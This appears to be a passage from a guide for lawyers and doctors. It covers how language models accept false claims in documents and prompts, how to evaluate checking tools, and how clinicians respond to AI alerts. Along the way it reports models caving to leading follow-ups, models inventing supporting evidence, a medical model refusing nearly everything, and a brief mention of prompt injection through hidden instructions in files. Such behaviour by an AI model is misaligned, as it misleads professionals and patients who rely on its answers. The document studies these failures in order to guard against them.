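In February 2026, Omar and a partly different team published a much larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Summaries differ on its size. Mount Sinai's announcement, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. The journal's editorial, which appears in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also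 gives 20 models, which is almost certainly the right number.

This time the researchers asked the models directly whether the text was wrong. In one neutral prompt, quoted by Science-Based Medicine, they told the model to review a recommendation and indicate whether it contained "any medically incorrect information". Other prompts added a bad argument for the claim, such as its popularity or a senior doctor's support.

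| Material or wording | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Neutral prompts, all material | 32% |
| Neutral prompts, hospital discharge notes | 46% |
| Neutral prompts, Reddit posts | 9% |
| With a senior doctor's endorsement | 35% |
| With a warning of serious consequences if ignored | 34% |

One altered discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

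Differences in the falsehoods themselves may explain at least part of the gap between 46% and 9%, which the researchers attribute to models trusting clinical language. The Reddit posts repeated common health myths, which many websites debunk, while the researchers had inserted new errors into the discharge notes. Models may have recognised the myths because they had read the corrections.

Adding an endorsement to a claim is a cleaner test of authority. In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt found that a senior doctor's support raised the models' acceptance of a claim by only about three points, while saying that many people supported it lowered acceptance by almost 20 points. Kumar and Chopra found a far stronger effect of authority, perhaps because their note supplied an answer, whereas the medical prompts encouraged the models to find fault.

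The models also differed widely. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims and Gemma 3 4B up to 64%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones, so a product trained on clinical text isn't necessarily safer for a hospital to use.

Both studies tested GPT-4o. It elaborated on 53% of the invented details when given no warning, but accepted only 10.6% of false claims when asked to judge them. The studies used different falsehoods, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to justify asking the model to check a document for false information as a separate task before asking for a summary.

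### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show students how information from the web gets into chatbots' answers. It supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who spent too long in front of screens. In early 2024 her team posted two blog posts and two preprints (papers put online before peer review) about it.

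The preprints were full of warning signs. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the lying loser", and his university and its city don't exist. Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the methods section said the whole paper, including its 50 participants, was made up. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

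In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that some of the questions put to the chatbots named the condition, while others mentioned only eyelid colour and blue light. The chatbots offered bixonimania as a diagnosis only after Osmanovic Thunström had ruled out conditions such as allergies and conjunctivitis and mentioned her screen time.

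She designed the experiment to show how web pages get into training data, but training probably doesn't explain the April answers. The first blog post was only a few weeks old, and companies usually take months to train and release a model. The chatbots more likely found the pages by searching the web. If so, the falsehood came through retrieval, which many products use to prevent fabrication.

Checking the citation would not have helped. The preprints existed and had working DOIs, so a lookup would have found them. They also described bixonimania as a condition linked to blue light, so a model checking that claim against them would have found support. Only someone who read the methods or acknowledgements, or looked for the disease elsewhere, would have noticed the problem.

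For a while, checking other sources could also have misled people, because a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. A search would then have turned up a journal article as well as a preprint, which looked like two separate sources, although the article had no evidence of its own. Osmanovic Thunström believes the article made the chatbots treat the condition as more credible.

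*Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026, and the preprint server withdrew both preprints. A PDF that a doctor saved in 2025 doesn't contain the retraction notice, so a model that reads only that file can't flag the retraction. Neither can a model that finished training before the retraction and doesn't search online. Anyone who relies on a paper should check the publisher's current page, where the notice normally appears.

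In 2026, chatbots given a list of symptoms were still suggesting bixonimania, an invented condition. Several began to correct themselves after *Nature* described the experiment that April. The experiment doesn't show how often planted falsehoods fool chatbots. But the corrections suggest that models recognise a hoax much more easily once somebody has exposed it in print. That won't help with a false statement in a client's file, because no journal will expose it.

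### False premises in questions

Users also pass on falsehoods in their own questions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests each. The mildest was a neutral question. The other four were worded with increasing certainty that the claim was true, and the last demanded an article supporting it with citations. For the cold milk advice, the requests would range from "Does cold milk help?" to "Write a leaflet, with references, on why cold milk helps."

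The table shows how often six models confirmed true claims and challenged false ones, averaged over the five kinds of request. The first figure in each pair is with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the second is with reasoning on.

| Model | True claims confirmed | False claims challenged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64% → 75% | 45% → 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 77% → 70% | 55% → 67% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80% → 77% | 60% → 66% |
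| GPT-5 Mini | 74% → 74% | 63% → 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% → 83% | 72% → 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% → 86% | 69% → 74% |

Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the requests were most strongly worded. Part of this is instruction-following, since a model told to support a claim may do so even when it can identify the claim as false. But lawyers routinely ask for one-sided arguments, as Schwartz did, so these failures still matter to them.

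The researchers also read 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning before supporting the claim, so the reasoning is worth reading where a product displays it. About 12% of the answers contained invented evidence, almost always because the user had asked for an article or report supporting the claim.

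A more skeptical model can give fewer correct answers overall. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B challenged more false claims but confirmed fewer true ones. If 5% of a user's questions rested on a false claim and the rest on true ones, the reasoning version would give about six fewer correct answers per hundred. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found a similar problem in systems that extract the assumptions behind a question and check each one. These systems did well on questions with false assumptions but got worse at ordinary questions, because the fact-checking step tended to reject any assumption it couldn't prove.

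A false premise can also come later in the conversation. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology asked chatbots more than 40,000 questions about films and novels, then nudged them towards false answers. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* reports that Gemini and DeepSeek gave in nearly half the time, while Claude was the most resistant. A lawyer who wants an honest opinion should avoid hinting at the answer they hope for, even in a follow-up.

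### Requests that make no sense

Some questions have no true answer because they combine real terms in a meaningless way. A legal example would be "What is the half-life of an indemnity clause?" *BullshitBench*, a test by Peter Gostev (petergpt), contains 100 such questions, with 15 on law, 15 on medicine and the rest on software, finance and physics. Three models grade each answer as a clear rejection, a partial objection or an acceptance of the nonsense.

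Arena reports results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and the share of questions clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score. Qwen 3.5, an open model, rejected 78% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 rejected 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. The chat version of GPT-5.5, added in May 2026, clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions and partly objected to another 39. All these models now have successors, but the differences between companies were so large that it is worth testing any model a firm plans to use with a few nonsense questions from the firm's own field.

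Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three graders, which could have helped its score, though the other two came from OpenAI and Google. The test also has no sensible questions, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%.

For several families of models, longer reasoning led to fewer rejections. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra time to construct an answer. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning helped somewhat, perhaps because a model can compare a false claim with facts it remembers. It has no such facts to compare with a meaningless concept, such as the half-life of an indemnity clause.

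### An opponent's brief and a client's evidence

Researchers have measured these problems much less in law than in medicine. Liu and colleagues tested agents on excerpts from briefs, but the agents looked only for errors in citations, quotations and descriptions of cases. Briefs also contain statements about the events in dispute, which no case database can confirm.

Suppose a landlord's brief states that the tenant received notice on 3 March, and the tenant's lawyer asks a model to draft a reply. The model has no other information about these people, and a false date looks exactly like a true one. Unless the lawyer questions the date, the model will probably treat it as settled and draft a reply that argues about something else.

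The model can be much more useful if it can also compare the brief with the delivery receipt and the tenant's emails. Demir and Canbaz found that models detect claims that contradict a court decision more reliably than claims that the decision doesn't mention. If the same is true of exhibits, a model should be fairly good at detecting that the receipt gives a different date, but less good at detecting that no exhibit gives a date at all. The lawyer can explicitly ask for a list of the facts in the brief that none of the exhibits mention.

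A client's evidence needs the same treatment. The police officer who had Copilot write a victim's statement started from a transcript of interviews. Someone reading only the finished statement is unlikely to know which parts came from the victim, but comparing it with the transcript would show what Copilot had added. It therefore makes sense to ask for the recording, transcript or notes behind any polished statement.

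Files can also contain instructions aimed at the model, sometimes hidden from human readers. This is called prompt injection. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but as Kumar and Chopra point out, a model that ignores them could still treat a false statement in the same file as true.

### A procedure for screening documents

The aim is to keep "the document says this" separate from "this is so" until there is evidence for the second.

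1. List the claims that the task depends on. A discharge note may contain fifty statements, of which only four affect the next prescription.
2. Start with the claims that would do most harm if they were false. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that an invented treatment protocol and an invented citation can have very different consequences for a patient, though a simple count of errors treats them alike.
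3. Note who made each claim and how that person could know.
4. Look for independent grounds, meaning evidence that comes neither from the document nor from anything that relies on it.
5. Check whether anyone has retracted, replaced or overturned the source.
6. State a claim as fact only if it has independent grounds. Attribute the others to whoever made them.

A model can do much of the first and fourth steps. A suitable instruction is: "List the claims in this document that my answer would depend on. For each one, give any evidence from outside the document, with a source I can open. If you have none, write 'document only'." The user then has to open those sources, since the model may have invented them.

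For important claims, it also helps to ask again in a new conversation without the document, so that its wording can't influence the answer. An open question such as "How should a patient with a bleeding oesophagus be treated?" works best because it is less leading than "Is cold milk recommended?"

| Claim | Possible independent grounds | Wording if there are none |
|---|---|---|
| Cold milk soothes a bleeding oesophagus (discharge note) | A current treatment guideline | "The previous hospital advised cold milk. We found no guideline that recommends it." |
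| The tenant received notice on 3 March (landlord's brief) | The delivery receipt or the tenant's emails | "The landlord claims that the tenant received notice on 3 March." |
| Blue light causes bixonimania (preprint) | A study by other researchers with their own patients | "One preprint, not peer reviewed, describes such a condition." |

Most of what a client says about private events will get the label "document only", and much of it will be true. A model that treated every such claim as suspect would be rejecting whatever it couldn't prove, which is the mistake *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* describes. The label shows the lawyer which facts to ask the client about, and the doctor which ones to confirm with the patient or the previous hospital before acting on them.

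## Choosing and testing a checking tool

An office that wants software to do some of this checking has to choose between tools that make different mistakes. Researchers usually publish a tool's recall and false positive rate, and vendors often give a single accuracy figure. None of these figures directly shows how many flags staff will have to review or how many errors the tool will miss.

### From error rates to workload

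In Verma's tests on court opinions, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning caught more of the wrong pages than Claude Opus 4.6 (59.8% against 36.5%), but it also flagged more good citations (13.1% against 4.1%). The table shows what happens if an office runs each of the two models over 1,000 pinpoint citations.

| Model and base rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
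| GPT-5.4, 5% wrong | 30 | 20 | 124 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5% wrong | 18 | 32 | 39 | 32% |
| GPT-5.4, 25% wrong | 150 | 100 | 98 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 25% wrong | 91 | 159 | 31 | 75% |

The last column comes from the formula

precision = b × R / (b × R + (1 − b) × F)

where b is the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate. About one GPT-5.4 flag in five is right at the lower base rate and three in five at the higher one, so a vendor who quotes precision without a base rate has told the buyer very little.

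Both base rates are realistic, at least in medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 claims in medical publications against their cited sources. It estimates that 16.9% of such claims are wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresent the source. A typical minor error was "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The rate has not improved since the 1980s, and nearly all of these publications are older than ChatGPT, so people made the mistakes without it.

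The studies differed so much that Baethge and Jergas would expect a new one to find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. That range is too wide to give an office its base rate, so the office has to measure its own.

### Weighing a missed error against a review

Let M be the cost of an error that gets through and r the cost of reviewing one flag. The total cost of using a checker is then

cost = M × errors missed + r × flags

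At a 5% base rate, GPT-5.4 catches about 12 more errors than Claude Opus 4.6 in 1,000 citations but raises 97 more flags. It is the better choice if one missed error costs more than about 8.3 reviews. For any two checkers, the one with the higher recall is worth its extra flags when

M / r > 1 + ((1 − b) / b) × (F₁ − F₂) / (R₁ − R₂)

where R₁ and F₁ belong to the checker with the higher recall. At a 25% base rate the answer falls to 2.2 reviews, because more of the extra flags are real errors.

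Suppose reviewing a citation takes ten minutes. The table shows the total hours for 1,000 citations with 50 errors, and adds two options that need no software.

| Cost of one missed error | Check nothing | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Read every cited page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 | 41 | 46 | 167 |
| 4 hours | 200 | 137 | 106 | 167 |
| 8 hours | 400 | 264 | 187 | 167 |

Claude Opus 4.6 takes the least staff time overall if a missed error wastes one hour, and GPT-5.4 takes the least if it wastes four. If it wastes eight, the office loses the least time by reading every cited page itself. Of the 846 citations that GPT-5.4 passes, 20 (2.4%) are still wrong. Spending ten minutes checking a passed citation therefore saves, on average, 2.4% of the time a missed error would waste, so the check is worthwhile when that time is more than about seven hours.

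As a general rule, an office should review any citation whose chance of being wrong is greater than r / M, where r is the time a review takes and M is the time a missed error wastes. If a tool gives well-calibrated probabilities, the office can set its threshold at r / M, which is about 4% when a missed error wastes four hours. A tool that flags only citations that are more likely wrong than right suits an office where a missed error wastes just twice as much time as a review takes, which is true for few lawyers or doctors.

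These sums assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake and that every error is equally serious. Verma did not measure how long reviews take, so the ten minutes is only an illustration. An invented case can be far more serious than a wrong page number, so it makes sense to do the calculation separately for each type of error.

### Why published scores mislead

The rates used in these formulas often come from tests that are easier than real work. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed how far a score can fall when they studied false statements in peer reviews, the reports that scientists write on each other's papers. They used a language model to plant errors in reviews from two conferences, then trained the open model Qwen3-32B on one conference's reviews and tested it on the other's. In that test, 87% of the reviews it flagged contained an error.

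Two experts then read 1,161 real reviews without seeing any software's results and found 20 false statements. The trained model caught all 20 but also raised 252 false alarms, so 7% of its flags were correct. In a separate check of 200 flags from a larger collection of real reviews, 11 of the flags were correct.

Precision fell from 87% to 7% mostly because errors were much rarer in the real reviews. The published scores imply that about half of the test reviews contained a planted error, compared with 1.7% of the real ones. That difference alone would have cut precision to about 10%, even with the same recall and false positive rate. The false positive rate also rose, from roughly 13% to 22%. Good precision is still possible when errors are rare. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for the task, caught 17 of the 20 errors and raised only three false alarms.

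Planted errors can also contain accidental clues. Some tests run prewritten answers through a model instead of letting it write its own, a technique called teacher forcing. A detector that reads the model's activations may then react to how the text was produced rather than to whether it is false. According to *PARALLAX* (2026), this inflated AUROC scores by up to 0.43 in four of six widely used test sets, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When this flaw was controlled for, most established detectors did little better than chance.

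A tool's score also depends on the rule for counting a success. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) used a collection of texts in which several people had marked the false passages, and scored each person's markings against everyone else's. The same markings averaged 0.07 out of 1 when the rule required identical boundaries, and 0.75 when it accepted any marking that fell inside a passage somebody else had marked. Belikova and Rykov propose the second rule as an addition to existing ones, but a tool could get a full score under it by marking a single character in each false passage. They conclude that headline scores from different tests are not directly comparable.

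Letting models supply the answer key can make a test unreliable. Liu and colleagues used 300 model-written statements from an older collection, which labelled a statement correct if two model answers agreed. That method labelled 115 of the 300 correct, but a check against Westlaw confirmed only 42. At least 73 false statements were therefore labelled correct, and a checker would have lost points for catching them. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that itself uses automatic labels, warns against assuming that they are free of errors and recommends human review where safety is at stake.

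Tests on short passages may also fail to show how a tool copes with long documents. In the trial by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 reached its step limit 29.5% of the time even with excerpts that typically contained two citations, so its recall there is a poor guide to how it would handle a full brief.

Vendors have an interest in reporting good results, and regulators have challenged two of them over their figures. Workado sold a detector of AI-written text, not a fact-checker, and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. According to the complaint, this was because Workado had trained or tuned the model only for academic writing. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making effectiveness claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence. Buyers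 can ask any vendor for the evidence behind its claims.

The medical case involved Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company claimed a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) reports that the settlement requires clear and conspicuous disclosures about such metrics.

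A buyer can test a claim like this with simple arithmetic. To show with 95% confidence that errors are rarer than 1 in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen items and find no errors. Buyers can then ask the vendor how many items were checked and who checked them.

### An acceptance test

The safest evidence is a test on the office's own documents. Hospitals in particular have little else to go on: Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, found 21 relevant publications, of which only five reported experiments or evaluations of models. An office can run a test like this:

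1. Take a random sample of past documents from each kind of work and check every citation by hand.
2. Plant known errors of each type: invented sources, mismatched names, wrong pages, altered quotations and misstated findings.
3. Add genuine but obscure sources, such as decisions that have only a Westlaw number or articles from small journals.
4. Keep the answers hidden from the vendor and from whoever runs the tool.
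5. Run whole documents, with the settings the office would use every day.
6. Count catches and false alarms separately for each type of error, and for the obscure sources.
7. Repeat the test after every model update, with some new errors.

An invented case planted as a test needs a real series of law reports and a believable volume number, or the test will be too easy. When Liu and colleagues planted a false name or a non-existent case, they changed every mention of the citation, because otherwise a model could notice that two mentions disagreed. The changes should be made by hand or with simple rules, because when Verma had a language model write the errors, it often altered text that belonged to a different citation, which made the test items invalid.

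The obscure sources show whether the tool treats anything missing from its database as invented. Someone should check every apparent false alarm before counting it, since it may be a real error that the first check missed. Some cases will remain arguable, such as "factchecking" quoted as "fact checking". Liu and colleagues gave credit for flagging these but deducted nothing for passing them.

The test needs to be repeated because a newer model isn't always a better checker, as Verma found when testing GPT-5.4 without extra reasoning. A vendor may also change a product's model without changing the product's name, so the contract should require the vendor to give notice of model changes.

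### How many errors to plant

A tool that catches eight of ten planted errors has a measured recall of 80%, but its true recall could easily be 60% or 90%. A confidence interval shows the size of that uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) used simulated data to show that the usual formula for calculating this interval is unreliable for small tests. With 100 items, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets everything right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain.

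They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. The Wilson interval for a measured rate p on n items is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Free statistical software calculates it.

| Errors planted | Interval if the tool catches 80% | Interval if it catches all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–94% | 72–100% |
| 25 | 61–91% | 87–100% |
| 50 | 67–89% | 93–100% |
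| 100 | 71–87% | 96–100% |
| 200 | 74–85% | 98–100% |

A sensible minimum is 50 errors of each type, or 250 for the five types. With only 10 of each, the office could hardly tell a good tool from a mediocre one. Bowyer and colleagues advise treating each subtask separately, so a total of 250 isn't enough if only five are altered quotations. The errors should also come from many different documents. The tool will probably catch or miss all the errors in one badly scanned brief together, so the office learns less from them than from the same number spread over several briefs.

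Published studies have the same limits. The percentages Liu and colleagues report imply that their test contained 53 wrong page numbers, and GPT-5's recall of 52.8% on these has a margin of 16 points either way. For non-existent cases, they report that GPT-5 had a recall of 100% with a margin of zero, which is an example of the zero-width problem. The test seems to have included only 31 such cases, and the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%.

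The test also needs many genuine citations to measure false alarms. If a tool flags 39 of 300 genuine citations, its false positive rate is 13%, with an interval of 10% to 17%. In a set of 1,000 citations of which 5% are wrong, it would raise about 90 to 165 false alarms. The office should decide beforehand what result it will accept, or it may make excuses for a tool it already likes.

### Confidentiality, price and records

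A checker may need much less of a client's document than people tend to send. To check whether a case exists, the office has to send only the citation. To check whether the case supports a claim, it has to send the claim and the cited page, usually without any names. It is harder to limit what is sent when screening a client's evidence or a patient's notes, because the tool has to read the contents. Fierce Healthcare notes that the hospitals using Pieces were sending it their patients' data in real time.

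Before testing a tool, the office should get written answers about where the data goes, who can read it, how long the vendor keeps it and whether anyone will train models on it. Public records are the safest material for an acceptance test, and a hospital can use invented patient records. Running an open model on the office's own computers keeps the data inside, but the small models that fit on ordinary machines may be much weaker. Qwen3-8B found about half as many of the planted errors as GPT-5 in the trial by Liu and colleagues.

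Using a checking tool often involves review time and search fees on top of the software's price. For a brief with 40 pinpoint citations, 5% of them wrong, GPT-5.4 would raise about six flags, which would take about an hour to check at ten minutes each. Claude Opus 4.6 would raise about two. If a free database lacks one citation in ten, as in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, four more citations would need a search elsewhere. That could add $400 at $100 a search, the highest commercial rate they mention.

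Agents also take time. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, with about 3.5 citations in each, so a 40-citation brief might need around 175 steps. A per-document price quote should state the longest document it covers and what the tool does when it runs out of steps.

For each document, the office should keep a record of:

- the version of the document, the date, the tool, the model and its settings
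- the verdict on each citation, with the source and passage behind it
- who reviewed each flag and what they decided
- everything that the tool or the reviewer did not check

These records gradually replace the assumptions in the cost formula with real numbers, such as the minutes per review and the share of flags that were right. They don't include the errors the tool missed, so somebody also has to check a random sample of the citations it passed. If the tool performs like GPT-5.4 and 5% of citations are wrong, a sample of 300 passed citations should contain about seven errors. Finding 20 would mean that the tool has got worse or the documents contain more errors, and either would be a reason to repeat the acceptance test.

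## How people respond to a model's warnings

A flag prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, so an office may know what share of false citations its checker flags and still file some of the flagged ones. People may also assume that information is correct because it wasn't flagged. The clearest experiments on these reactions come from medicine, where researchers have given doctors wrong advice to see how much they would accept.

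### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation bias* means accepting an automated recommendation and disregarding evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each image had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

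| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't seem to be enough either. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three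 of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who got error-free advice. Because those scores are averages over all six cases, the doctors lost about 23 points per case with a planted error, assuming both groups did equally well on the other three.

Every doctor in that trial had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice made accurate decisions far more likely, and wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

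Doctors also disregard good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and took 519 seconds per case, while those without it scored 74% and took 565 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors who had access to it missed most of what it could have contributed.

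Outright copying may be less common with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely tell which notes came from chatbot-assisted consultations. That is reassuring, but the result would have been the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

### Alarms that nobody acts on

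When software raises too many alarms, people stop paying attention to them. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tried to avoid it when building AI Consult, a checker that uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed the tool and what happened in 39,849 visits. AI Consult shows a green tick if it finds nothing wrong, a yellow bell that the clinician can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

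In early tests, gaps in the patient's history triggered red alerts too often. Acknowledging one alert could also set off another about notes the clinician hadn't finished. Penda made the criteria more lenient and fixed the fault, then gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, the software ran the same checks but hid the results, so the researchers could count the alerts these clinicians would have seen.

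At first the alerts made little difference. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red problem unresolved, although Penda's reviewers found the alerts generally sound. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved problem fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 12.7% afterwards.

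These results can't be attributed to alarm fatigue alone, because some early alerts arrived too late to be useful. The effect of faster software also can't be separated from that of coaching. But the first month suggests that it's risky to install a checker and leave staff to use it without support. Coaching didn't help everyone, either. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse towards the end.

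A green tick from AI Consult was only weak assurance that a diagnosis or treatment plan was correct. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found errors in 20.5% of diagnoses and 33.6% of treatment plans where the tool's last response had been green, compared with 46.2% and 68.1% where it had been red. These figures are rough because the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error.

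### Whether patients did better

Overall, the reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The reviewers saw only the written records, and some clinicians may have learned to write notes that didn't trigger the tool's warnings.

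In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients benefited from AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that the trial could have detected only a large effect. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

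Experts who reviewed the records were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan in the AI group. They also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 72% of these responses unjustified. Penda offered no extra incentives to follow the alerts this time, which may partly explain why patients gained so little. The tool cost four cents per patient and hardly lengthened the visits, which typically took 11 minutes in both groups.

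Individual patients can still benefit a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with helping to catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She said she would have missed it on any other day.

These are the most direct measurements of whether automated checking reduces the errors that reach people. They suggest that checking clearly improves records but has, at most, a modest effect on recovery. The results can't be applied to court filings or published articles, where a single invented citation causes harm in a different way.

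### AI fact-checks of headlines

An early experiment with ordinary readers shows how a fairly accurate checker can fail to help. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half true and half false. One group said whether they believed each headline and another whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw no fact-checks, some saw checks written by humans, some had to see ChatGPT's checks, and some could open ChatGPT's checks with a button. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, gave these verdicts:

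| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

A reader who believed every headline except those marked false would have been right about 34 of the 40, but the participants didn't do this. DeVerna and colleagues measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones they believe. ChatGPT's checks didn't change discernment significantly, whether people had to see them or could choose whether to. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points.

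When ChatGPT wrongly marked a true headline as false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points, perhaps because its answers often began with words such as "It is possible that". ChatGPT was unsure about only two false headlines, so the second result is fragile. The comparison with human checks is also uneven, because ChatGPT was unsure about most of the true headlines, where the human checks helped most.

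People who chose to open ChatGPT's checks were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones it had correctly marked as false. This may be due more to the kind of people who open such checks than to the checks themselves, since participants decided for themselves whether to look.

For a lawyer's checking tool, the "unsure" result matters most. A busy reader may take the label "unresolved" as mild approval of a citation, so the label needs an instruction beside it, such as "not found in CourtListener; look it up in Westlaw".

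### How sure a model sounds

A model's internal probabilities can contain a useful warning that is missing from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, with the models' usual explanations. The participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers used the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well these estimates and the models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, and the participants' estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

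In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and their stated certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". People sensibly trusted the unsure answers less. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people were better at judging which of the model's answers were right. Their own answers didn't improve, because they knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. A professional can make better use of the warnings, because knowing which answer is doubtful is enough reason to look it up.

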